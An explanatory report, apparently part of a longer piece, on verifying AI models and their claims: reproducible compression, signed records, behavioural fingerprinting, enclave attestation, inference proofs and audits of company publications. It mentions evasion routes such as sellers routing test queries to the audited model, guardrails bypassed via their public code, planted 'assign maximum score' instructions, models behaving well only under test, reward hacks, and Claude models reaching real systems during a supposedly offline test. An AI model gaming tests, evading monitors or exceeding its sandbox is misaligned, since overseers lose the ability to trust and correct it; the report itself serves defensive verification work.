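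To link the two files, someone has to repeat the compression and compare the results. This works only if every honest attempt produces the same bytes, which often doesn't happen. The program searches for the best step size for each small block of weights, and tiny rounding differences can change which size it selects. For example, a computer that keeps two significant digits can get two different answers for 1.3 × 1.3 + 9.8. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.7 + 9.8 = 11.5, which rounds to 12. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 11.49, which rounds to 11. Compilers, the programs that translate source code for a processor, differ in which method they use.

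Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often outsiders have what they need to repeat the compression. In August 2026 they examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for compressed models, and found model files in 198. None of the 198 recorded enough to rebuild the file byte for byte. Up to 148 had obtainable source weights and calibration data, but all 198 lacked a record of the compiler, the processor type and the rounding method. This is partly a result of the format, because GGUF has no field for these details.

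The files can be rebuilt, though. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild two files from each of four repositories, and the model cards gave enough information for only one of the eight. They then supplied two missing settings, which were the rounding method and the precision of each part of the model. The precision was missing because the cards named a standard recipe, while the publisher had stored some parts differently. It can be read from the published file.

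With both settings, seven of the eight files matched on x86, the processor type in most PCs, and five matched on arm64, the type in recent Macs. The default rounding method on x86 was already correct, so setting the recipe was enough to produce the matches there. The file that didn't match on x86 came from an older version of the compression software, whose results also depend on the processor's instruction set.

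These matches cover the weights but not the file's metadata, which Liu and Tsai left out because the software writes local file paths into it. A rebuilt model's metadata, which can include templates like those Arif and colleagues tested, therefore needs a separate check.

Many compressed models also depend on a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. So far, this file can't be rebuilt. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. When they compressed the model with their version, 141 of its 335 parts came out different. The publisher therefore has to supply the original file and include its hash in a signed manifest.

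A check that accepts almost identical copies can miss changes that an exact rebuild would expose. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small changes among the 1.1 billion compressed weights of one model could pass for rounding differences. In another test, changes too small for their statistics to detect made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

A single compiler setting made the results identical on two kinds of computer for the four compression types tested, without measurably reducing quality. In September 2026, the proposal to build this setting into llama.cpp, the main software for compressing these models, was still open.

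Even an exact rebuild shows only where the copy came from. Other researchers have shown that a developer can prepare a model that behaves well until somebody compresses it. The rebuild would still match, because nobody would have tampered with the compression. A safety score for the original model is therefore weak evidence about the compressed one, and a useful test report has to give the hash of the file that people run.

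### Signed cards and bills of materials

Several published formats can put a model card or test result into a signed record with the model's hash. For example, CoSAI suggests adding the card as an extra field in the signed statement that OpenSSF Model Signing uses. If the seller used this format, the score of 91 would refer to one exact set of weights. The record would not cover the seller's system prompt, tools and filters unless the seller listed them as files too.

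A *bill of materials* is a list of the components in a product. CycloneDX, a standard format for such lists, began with ordinary software and now has fields for models and datasets, including their hashes. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) argues that these lists don't record how the components are related. A list can contain a dataset, a training program and a set of weights without showing that the program produced those weights from that dataset. The paper also says that the format lacks formal signing for datasets.

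The objection applies more to what CycloneDX requires than to what it allows. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that produces signed CycloneDX records and trains the model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. The platform hashes the dataset, the settings, the finished model and its scores, then signs the whole record. Hashing and signing took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

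Developers can't run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record, and the prototype supports only a few simple kinds of model. Everyone also has to trust whoever runs the platform and holds its signing key. A dataset with harmful but well-formed examples would pass, since the platform doesn't check the quality of the data. Most importantly for the purchasing agent, the record ends with training, so it doesn't cover the system that later uses the model.

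TAIBOM, a format from Safronov and colleagues, extends to the system in use. Separate signed records describe the training data, the training code, the weights, the settings and the program that runs the model, and each record points to the ones it depends on. If a seller later swapped the weights, the new weights would not match the record of the finished system.

This format also has gaps. For very large datasets, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing hashes of only a sample. If the sample covers a tenth of the data, a change to a single block has a 90% chance of going undetected. There is also no procedure yet for withdrawing trust from everything built on a dataset later found to be bad. Liu and Tsai add that none of the signing and bill-of-materials specifications they examined requires the calibration file, or a description of the build environment that would let others recreate it.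 A compressed model can therefore meet these specifications without having a verifiable link to the original.

All these records help someone who holds the files. The company could use them to check a model on its own computers, but the second agent runs on the seller's computers. The seller could show the company the correct record for the March system while running the April one.

### Recognising a model by its answers

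In *behavioural fingerprinting*, a tester sends the system a fixed set of short questions, records how often each answer comes back, and repeats the test later. If the pattern of answers has changed, something in the system has changed. The tester can do this without the files or the provider's help.

Very short answers can be enough to tell whether two samples came from the same model. When people ask a language model for a random number from 1 to 100, it tends to favour a few numbers, which differ from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that for a typical question of this kind, a model's most common answer made up 71 per cent of its replies. Given one pair of samples from the same model and one pair from different models, the paper's method could tell which was which 97 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 88 per cent when the reference sample came from a different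 hosting company.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests for each fingerprint and records when a service was stable and when it changed. Hourly checks need a method that uses fewer requests.

The method that Chauvin and colleagues used to detect Together AI's swap needs only 15 requests per check. It looks for questions for which two possible first words of the answer have almost the same score. A language model turns these scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature. If the scores of two words differ by *d* and the temperature is *T*, the higher-scoring word is e<sup>*d*/*T*</sup> times as likely as the other.

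Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" equal scores, and a small change to the model then puts "yes" ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, "yes" becomes only 1.01 times as likely as "no", a difference too small to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, "yes" becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the model almost never answers "no".

The tester asks five questions three times each, using questions on which the original model was about equally likely to give either of two answers. If nothing has changed, the three answers to a question will all match with a probability of 1/4. The chance of this happening on all five questions is (1/4)<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 1,000, so it would be strong evidence of a change, as long as the original odds were close to even.

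Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints in this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The host's public notes directly confirmed only the Together AI swap. These endpoints were fairly cheap, and checking one every hour would cost about 52 cents a year. In a wider search of 131 endpoints, they found no suitable question for about a fifth. The method also fails when a provider hides a model's first words, as some do with models that reason before they answer.

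A fingerprint must be taken before a model swap to detect it, so one that the company takes in May can't reveal a swap in April. The auditor would have needed to take one in March, during the customs test, and publish it with the score. Even then, a later mismatch would not show what had changed, because a cheaper model and a harmless software update can both cause one.

A fault that affects only some requests is harder to detect. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse, and the company took weeks to detect them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A check that sent 15 requests at that point would have included two or three affected ones on average, probably too few to notice.

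Testers may also lack the access they need. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as having terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover benchmarking. The cheapest method also requires the tester to set a very low temperature and see the first word of the output. An agent for hire that accepts only whole tasks, such as a set of customs forms, may allow neither.

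A dishonest seller is the hardest case, because if it recognises the test questions, it can send them to the old model and everyone else's requests to the new one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using some public questions, so that others can repeat the check, and some secret ones that change over time. If the answers to the secret questions shift while the answers to the public ones stay the same, the seller may be hiding something. The secret questions also have to look like ordinary traffic and come from varied accounts and locations.

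Ristea and Mavroudis don't expect fingerprinting to provide proof when a seller is determined to deceive. They recommend it for researchers who want to know whether a system has changed since an earlier study. For audits of a provider that has a reason to hide a change, they recommend remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a record of the software it is running.

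## Proving that a test was run or a guardrail applied

The sixth of the seven questions is whether anyone ran the test or applied the rule that a signed file describes. The seller could have made up its score of 91 on the customs forms. It could also publish a policy that requires a *guardrail*, a program that checks what an agent reads, does and writes, and then leave the guardrail switched off. The purchasing agent's company can't watch the seller's computers, so it needs evidence from the computation itself. Special processors can supply it, and so can mathematical proofs, though the proofs take much more computing.

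### Remote attestation step by step

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that runs code the processor's owner cannot silently alter. The processor prevents the operating system and the owner's administrators from reading or changing the enclave's memory. In *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a statement about the code in the enclave, and a remote party checks it.

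Suppose the seller and the auditor agree on a test program and publish it. In a toy version, the program is the single line "Count forms filled in correctly", and its letters add up to 334.

1. The seller loads the program into an enclave. The hardware hashes it and records the result, 334, which engineers call the *measurement*.
2. The auditor sends a *nonce*, a random number for this test only. Here it is 25.
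3. The program loads the second agent's model and the test forms and hashes them, which gives 62 for the model and 90 for the forms.
4. The program runs the test and writes "Customs forms 91", which has the hash 272.
5. The hardware signs the statement "program 334, model 62, forms 90, nonce 25, result 272". The statement's hash is 1,137 and the signature is 1,019.
6. The auditor raises 1,019 to the power of 3, divides by 1,189 and gets a remainder of 1,137, so the signature fits. The pair 3 and 1,189 is the chip's public key, and a certificate from the chip maker shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
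7. The auditor hashes the published program, gets 334, and confirms that the nonce is 25. A statement left over from an earlier test would have a different nonce.

The seller might prefer a program that reads "Count forms filled in", which gives credit for wrong answers too. Its measurement would be 215, and the seller can't make the hardware sign 334 for it.

The hardware measures only the program, and the program produces the hashes of the model, the forms and the result. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a checker can rely on these hashes because the code is public and anyone can see how it computes them. A program that recorded whatever hash the seller typed in would also have a valid measurement, so somebody has to read the code and be able to compile it to exactly the bytes that the hardware measured.

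### A safety test inside an enclave

Audits of closed models often stall because the provider wants to keep the model's weights secret and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret, since a provider who had them could train the model on the answers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which both sides send their material to an enclave instead of to each other. The enclave creates a pair of keys and attests to the public one. The provider and the auditor each check that attestation before encrypting their files so that only the enclave can read them. The program inside runs the test and releases a single overall score. It also publishes a signed statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the test code in a transparency log.

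A second protocol checks the model in use. A new enclave loads the provider's model, compares its hash with the one in the log, and stops if they differ. Each reply then comes with an attestation that links the user's prompt, the reply, the model and its score. If the seller had used this design, its cheaper April model would have failed the comparison, and the enclave would not have served it under the claim made about the March model.

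The design also has an optional step in which an enclave compresses the model and signs a link between the original and the copy. Liu and Tsai found this link missing from popular compressed models, and here it can be checked without rebuilding the file. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could deploy the full model and cite the audit of the compressed copy as a valid approximation. Their own results make this doubtful, because the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, while the full-precision model scored 58.9 per cent.

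They built a prototype with Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, and a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations. The table shows its speed and cost in tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
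|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that is for the ordinary processor. In the enclave, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours, compared with about 8 minutes on the GPU.

Most of the delay came from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave was only a tenth slower than the same four cores outside it. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to fall to about five times on GPUs with built-in protection, but noted that this protection could not yet span the several GPUs that large models need. That limit has since eased. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between GPUs and combines an attestation from the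 processor with one from the GPU.

Like a log entry, a valid attestation doesn't show earlier attempts with worse scores. Whoever runs the machine also controls its network connection, and could cut it before a poor score reached the log. Requiring the log to include every test that starts would help, but somebody would have to look for tests that never finished.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

Unlike a test, which happens once, a guardrail has to work on every message. Jin and colleagues, from the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, use attestation to show that a particular guardrail checked a particular reply. Agent developers usually treat their prompts as trade secrets, so the design splits the software in two. The public part contains the guardrail and a wrapper that passes messages to and from the agent. The hardware measures this part but not the developer's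 private agent, which loads afterwards.

In the prototype, an OpenClaw agent ran inside one of Amazon's enclaves. It could reach a language model only through a small relay in the same enclave, which applied the guardrail to the agent's inputs, tool calls and replies. People who chatted with the agent on Telegram could ask for an attestation of its answer.

To simulate tampering, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's reply in 100. The check caught every change. Hashes and signatures should catch all such changes, so the trials show that the software compares them properly. The trials do not test the enclave's defences or whether the guardrail's decisions are correct.

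The enclave added a modest delay. Replies and guardrail checks took 25 to 38 per cent longer, or about a third on average. Producing an attestation added a tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's entire software environment in memory. The ratio is large because the cheaper server is tiny. The monthly bill rises from about $8 to $140, which a company that sells an agent can probably afford.

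The guardrail itself performed much worse than the proof. For unsafe content, Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe. It scored an F1 of 0.56 on unsafe items. F1 combines two rates:

- *precision*, the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe, which was 0.59
- *recall*, the share of unsafe messages that the guardrail flags, which was 0.54

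The guardrail's F1 score is 0.56, calculated from its precision (0.59) and recall (0.54) as 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54). For every 100 unsafe messages, it would catch 54 and miss 46, and it would also flag about 38 harmless ones. Each of the 46 missed messages could carry a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it.

Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety. The guardrail can make ordinary errors, and a dishonest developer can also design an agent whose harmful answers get past it by studying its code, which has to be public for users to check it. They give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a genuine proof. The private agent might also bypass the guardrail altogether if it can run commands inside the enclave, so they suggest limiting the private part of the agent to prompts, which can't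 run as programs.

In the prototype, the program called both Llama Guard and GPT-5.1, the agent's own model, over the internet through a commercial service rather than running them in the enclave. The attestation covers only the code that makes the calls, so users still have to trust the service to run the right models. The chat version also leaves the user's question out of the signed statement, so the reply "Yes, that is safe" would have a valid attestation whatever the question was.

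### A secret rubric and Apple's public log

The guardrail design uses public rules and a hidden agent, but sometimes the rules have to stay secret. If a research funder uses a language model to help score grant proposals, applicants who know the rubric can write for it instead of doing better science. But if the rubric is secret, a rejected applicant may suspect that the funder changed it halfway through.

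*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes combining a commitment with attestation. When the funder adopts its policy, it signs a manifest containing the hashes of the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the software, and records the manifest in a public log. An enclave later scores each proposal and signs a bundle containing the enclave's measurement, the proposal's hash, the scores and the time. An appeal board can compare the bundle with the manifest. If they match, the funder used the rubric it had committed to, and the applicant learns this without reading the rubric. A human panel makes the final decision.

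Bicakci has not built a prototype, and part of the design runs outside the enclave. Before a proposal reaches the model, separate software strips out hidden text, in case an applicant has planted instructions such as "assign maximum score". The same software could drop a paragraph that helps the applicant, and the attestation alone would not reveal the loss. The bundle therefore includes the proposal's hash before and after this cleaning, so an auditor can repeat the step and compare the results. The funder also writes the manifest, which gives it a conflict of interest, and Bicakci would prefer an independent body to maintain it.

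Apple uses attestation and a public log on a much larger scale in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple enters the measurement of every software version for these servers in the log, and a phone encrypts its request so that only servers running a logged version can read it. The phone makes this check automatically before any data leaves, whereas in the audit and grant designs somebody examines the evidence afterwards. The purchasing agent's harness could make the same check before sending the company's customs details to the second agent.

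Schnabl and colleagues cite Apple's service as a precedent for letting anyone rebuild and inspect the software. Researchers can inspect the finished programs, which Apple publishes, but Apple has released the source code for only some components, so they can't rebuild the rest. As with any transparency log, the protection also depends on someone looking at what Apple lists.

### Whom the checker still trusts

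With attestation, the purchasing agent's company no longer has to take the seller's word about what the seller's computers ran, but it does have to trust other parties.

Anyone who relies on this kind of attestation has to trust the chip maker, because its certificate is the root of trust. If the maker certified a false key or lost control of its own, someone could make any statement look genuine. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that the maker's firmware must be trusted too, and objects that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

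The cloud host must also be trusted, and with Nitro Enclaves, Amazon is both the host and the hardware maker. Jin and colleagues see this as an advantage because a developer who already rents servers from Amazon doesn't need a separate auditor. The advantage is smaller for the buyer, who may have no relationship with Amazon. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Apple comes close to having that control because it designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers.

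It also matters who wrote the measured code, because a measurement can be genuine even if the program is faulty, and few buyers will read the program themselves. Jin and colleagues hope researchers will agree on which guardrails count as good practice, so that ordinary users can require those.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. Each reader could then decide which maker's attestation to trust. But every additional enclave holds another copy of the weights and the questions, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

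In 2025, researchers reported physical attacks that undermined some of the attestation keys in these processors. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues say their design keeps out such attackers and name Intel's and AMD's technology as suitable for it, so their claim now looks too strong. The risk depends on where the machine is. A large cloud company guards its buildings and has little reason to help one customer cheat another, but if the second agent runs on a server in the seller's own office, the seller has physical access to it.

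Attestation is not yet routine for large AI services. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working on enclaves for their commercial models, but that the industry lacks a common format for attestations from different hardware makers. A harness that worked with several vendors would need separate verification software for each kind of hardware.

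### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. In the toy blocklist, the security firm used one to show that it had applied its secret number correctly. A similar proof can cover a whole language model. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and, with each reply, proves that the committed weights turn the prompt into that reply, without revealing the weights. Anyone can check the proof, even years later, without trusting a chip maker or a cloud host.

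Such a proof would be of little use if checking it took as long as running the model. Random checks avoid this. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, so suppose the seller claims the following product:

| First table | Second table | Claimed product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The checker picks two random numbers, 2 and 3, and multiplies them into each row of the second table. The rows give 5 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 28 and 7 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 38. Multiplying 28 and 38 into the rows of the first table gives 104 and 236. The checker then multiplies 2 and 3 into the rows of the claimed product and again gets 104 and 236, so the claim passes the check. If the seller had written 51 in place of 50, the last number would be 239 instead of 236.

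Finding the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 tables the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while this check takes three million. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks, and the checker uses the provider's commitments instead of the tables, so it never needs to see the weights.

Generating a proof still takes the provider a lot of computation, but much less than it used to. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, can cover an input of about 2,000 tokens in one proof. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days for a 2,000-token reply, which is too high because it assumes a separate 803-second proof for every token. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs prohibitively slow for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, two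 new systems had handled models of that size or larger.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 s for about 2,000 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. FlashProve's model also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compared published systems and found proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Where the developers gave a baseline, proving took between 10 and 1,000 times as long as running the model.

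Anthropic, which developed FlashProve, gives the example in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on a Meta model, so it doesn't yet let customers check Claude. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

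Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes limits of FlashProve's proofs. By default, a proof checks one token, the model's most likely next word after a given text. A looser optional check covers every token of a reply. FlashProve doesn't verify the random choices that models usually make between likely words, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter reply. One commitment to the weights lasts for at most 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. Solberg developed Sable, a competing system, but also credits FlashProve with several advantages, including much smaller proofs.

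A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. Generating the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But the proof isn't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 would expose them. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public, and for auditors who can handle a 135-megabyte proof.

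Song raises a more basic objection, that these systems don't prove the computation providers normally run. Language models calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can depend on the hardware and the order of the steps. A proof needs exact whole numbers, so Sable and FlashProve each replace the model with a whole-number version. On ordinary text, the most likely next word differed from the original model's in 7 to 9 per cent of positions for FlashProve's version and about 14 per cent for Sable's. An honest provider that served the original model and tried to prove its replies with the whole-number version would often fail. If each position had an independent 7 per cent chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match throughout about once in 1,400 attempts.

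A provider can avoid the problem by serving the whole-number version, as Solberg intends. The proof then applies to the model customers actually use, though that model differs slightly from the original. In Solberg's tests on two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on an exam benchmark and a set of mathematics problems. That difference seems tolerable, provided that any safety tests also use the whole-number version.

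Song's alternative checks random samples of the original computation. By default, it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, because the usual ways of cheating, such as swapping the model, cause errors in nearly all of it. A provider who knew the threshold could cheat on a smaller share of the computation for every reply. One proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

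Speed matters less for a test than for a live service, because a test runs once. If each of the hundred customs forms needed 4,096 tokens, Sable could prove all the answers in under three hours on a single GPU, for about $6.40. The proof would cover the model's arithmetic but not the harness or the tools, which also affect whether an agent fills in a form correctly. An enclave can run the model, harness and tools together and attest to all of them. Attestation is therefore the more practical choice today for the second agent as a whole, even though it depends on more parties.

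### A genuine score and a meaningful one

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can both support the claim that a test produced a particular score, but not the claim that the test measures safety. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues list MMLU among common AI safety benchmarks, but MMLU's questions test knowledge of subjects such as history and physics. The prototype's attested score of 51.4 per cent is good evidence of how the model did on those questions, and almost no evidence of whether it would help somebody commit fraud.

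An attested score may not be typical of the model. The prototype's compressed model scored 51.4 per cent in the enclave, and 52.6 and 48.6 per cent in two runs outside it. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to the model's random choice of words. Any of these scores could have had a valid attestation, so a provider could have published the highest.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a case with much higher stakes, in which governments test each other's models. They expect enclaves to help show that both sides tested the right model, but doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. They also warn that the science of evaluation is immature, so evaluators may be unable to test for many important properties even with perfect hardware. A model might also behave well only when it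 recognises a test, and comparing hashes would not detect this because the weights would be the same in the test and in use.

Bicakci makes the same distinction for grants. If a rubric favours a fashionable style of proposal, attestation proves that the funder applied the unfair rubric consistently. In the purchasing example, if all hundred forms were for parcels of office paper, the score of 91 could be genuine and the company would still not know what the second agent does with a shipment of lithium batteries.

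## What AI companies publish and what outsiders can check

The second agent probably runs on a language model from a large AI company, and these companies publish far more about their models than the seller does about its agent. The purchasing agent's company can get descriptions of how a model is supposed to behave, test results, risk reports and sometimes the system prompt or weights. Whether it can verify a document depends on what it wants to confirm: that the document is unchanged since publication, that the AI company issued it, that the history of changes is complete, or that the document is *in force*, meaning that it matches the product now running.

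| Document | Unchanged? | Issued by the company? | Complete history? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour documents | Against a saved copy or hash | From its website or GitHub account | Can't be shown | No |
| xAI's system prompts | Against a saved commit hash | From its GitHub account | No, one known gap | No |
| System cards and risk reports | Against a saved copy | From its website | Announced changes only | No |
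| Signed model files | Yes | Yes | Only if the company logs every release | Yes, if the customer runs the file |

A secure connection shows a visitor that a page came from the company's website, but the visitor can't use it to prove that to anyone else. If the company later denies having published a sentence, anyone shown an unsigned copy has to trust the person who saved it.

### Behaviour documents and system prompts

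OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. OpenAI keeps the Model Spec in a public GitHub repository, so a reader who saved a commit's hash can later check the text of that version against it. OpenAI could rewrite the repository's history, though, and only people with an older copy or hash would notice. Anthropic published a new constitution on its website in January 2026.

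Both documents state aims that the companies pursue through training, so even a verified copy doesn't show how a model behaves. Outsiders can test a model's behavior only by using it. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked which of more than 400 social issues GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek refused to write about. They found evidence that such tracking can detect unannounced changes in company policy.

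A system prompt is closer to the running product, because the provider's software sends it to the model with each conversation. In May 2025, after an unauthorised change led Grok to make racially charged statements, xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised regular updates. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the repository that November. The institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists its contents as prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and two features on X, plus the text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers.

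Readers can follow edits to these prompts closely. In July 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) traced a fix that told Grok not to search the web for its own identity, including three words that xAI added later. That same month, xAI blamed a series of antisemitic replies on a prompt with a line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct, but Willison found that line nowhere in the published history. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison urged it to make every new prompt appear there automatically. A Git history fixes the content and order of uploaded versions, but readers can't use it to discover a version that the company never uploaded.

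Other companies published less. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not disclose system prompts for their leading models, and Meta did not disclose them for its own hosted service. Anthropic disclosed its prompts but left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) nevertheless calls Anthropic's openness about prompts and behaviour documents the best in the industry.

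A published prompt can also differ from what the model receives. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that certain safeguards in Claude Fable 5 would be invisible to users, for instance because they modified the prompt. Willison quotes its estimate that they would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Within days of the disclosure, Anthropic responded to criticism by promising to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Users still have to trust the company to show a notice every time.

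Even an exact copy of the prompt may contain a false description of the system. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, recounts tests in which Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. The test machines were online, and three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations, but nobody noticed for about three months.

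### A risk report and its revision

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, 2026, concluded that the risk of serious harm from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic revised the report on April 10 and added a changelog. Both versions are on the company's server, so anyone can compare them.

The changelog lists four changes. Anthropic clarified which risks two passages were about, corrected the description of a test, replaced a reference to one evaluation with a general one, and added page numbers. The test concerned *reward hacks*, tricks by which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. The most important differences are these:

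| Passage | April 7 | April 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Anthropic has an achievable path to the faster progress needed to keep risks low | There is an achievable path to "significant improvement", at least for the kinds of failure found in this model |
| Outlook | No fundamental barriers to success | No fundamental barriers "at current and near-future capability levels" |
| Test of training monitor | Anthropic ran the monitoring system on a diverse set of reward hacks | Anthropic ran "a key component" of the system on a set of reward hacks |

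Anthropic describes the test candidly in the changelog. Both versions of the report state that the monitor caught about 90 per cent of the reward hacks, but readers of the first would have taken this as a result for the whole monitoring system, when the test covered only one component. Anthropic did not change its conclusion in the revised report, where it still judges the whole system to be strong, partly on the basis of that test.

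The changelog is less complete about the other two passages. It explains that they cover only failures like those found in Mythos Preview, not all future risks. It doesn't mention that the introduction's promise of low risk is now a promise of improvement, or that the outlook now applies only to current and near-future models. A reader can find these changes only by comparing the two versions.

The revised report's cover is still dated April 7, so a citation by title and date could mean either version. A hash would distinguish them, but the changelog doesn't include one for either version. Anthropic did publish hashes of unreleased reports on software flaws the same week. The report also defines the harmful actions it covers partly as those that go against Claude's constitution, without specifying which version of the constitution. If Anthropic edited the constitution, the report's scope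 could change while its text stayed the same.

Anthropic made a similar revision to the model's system card. The April 8 changelog entry in *System Card* (2026) records that the company removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview because it came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Outsiders have used the exact wording of these reports to hold Anthropic to its own rules. Its policy requires it to publish a discussion of risk when it releases a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that launch partners had access well before April 7, and cites the risk report's sentence on the order of release as evidence. That sentence is the same in both versions of the report. If Anthropic had changed it without notice, the argument would have depended on someone having saved a copy of the original.

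Comparing copies of a file cannot reveal what a company left out from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that it redacted parts of the Mythos report, and it planned to show those parts to some external reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found a later 186-page report, from August, moderately reassuring, presuming that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst.

It can also be unclear which model a report covers. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to a reasoning mode of Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google said the mode ran on the older model, so the existing safety evaluations applied. Google also said additional evaluations had confirmed the update was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its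 own model card. Gallagher infers that users had been using the new model all week, which is plausible, but outsiders could not confirm it.

### Edits without a notice

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, withdrew it, and republished it that afternoon with different scores. Forlini found the differences in snapshots from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, 2026).

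| Score | 2:23 pm | After 5 pm | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Hard mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Hard mathematics, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

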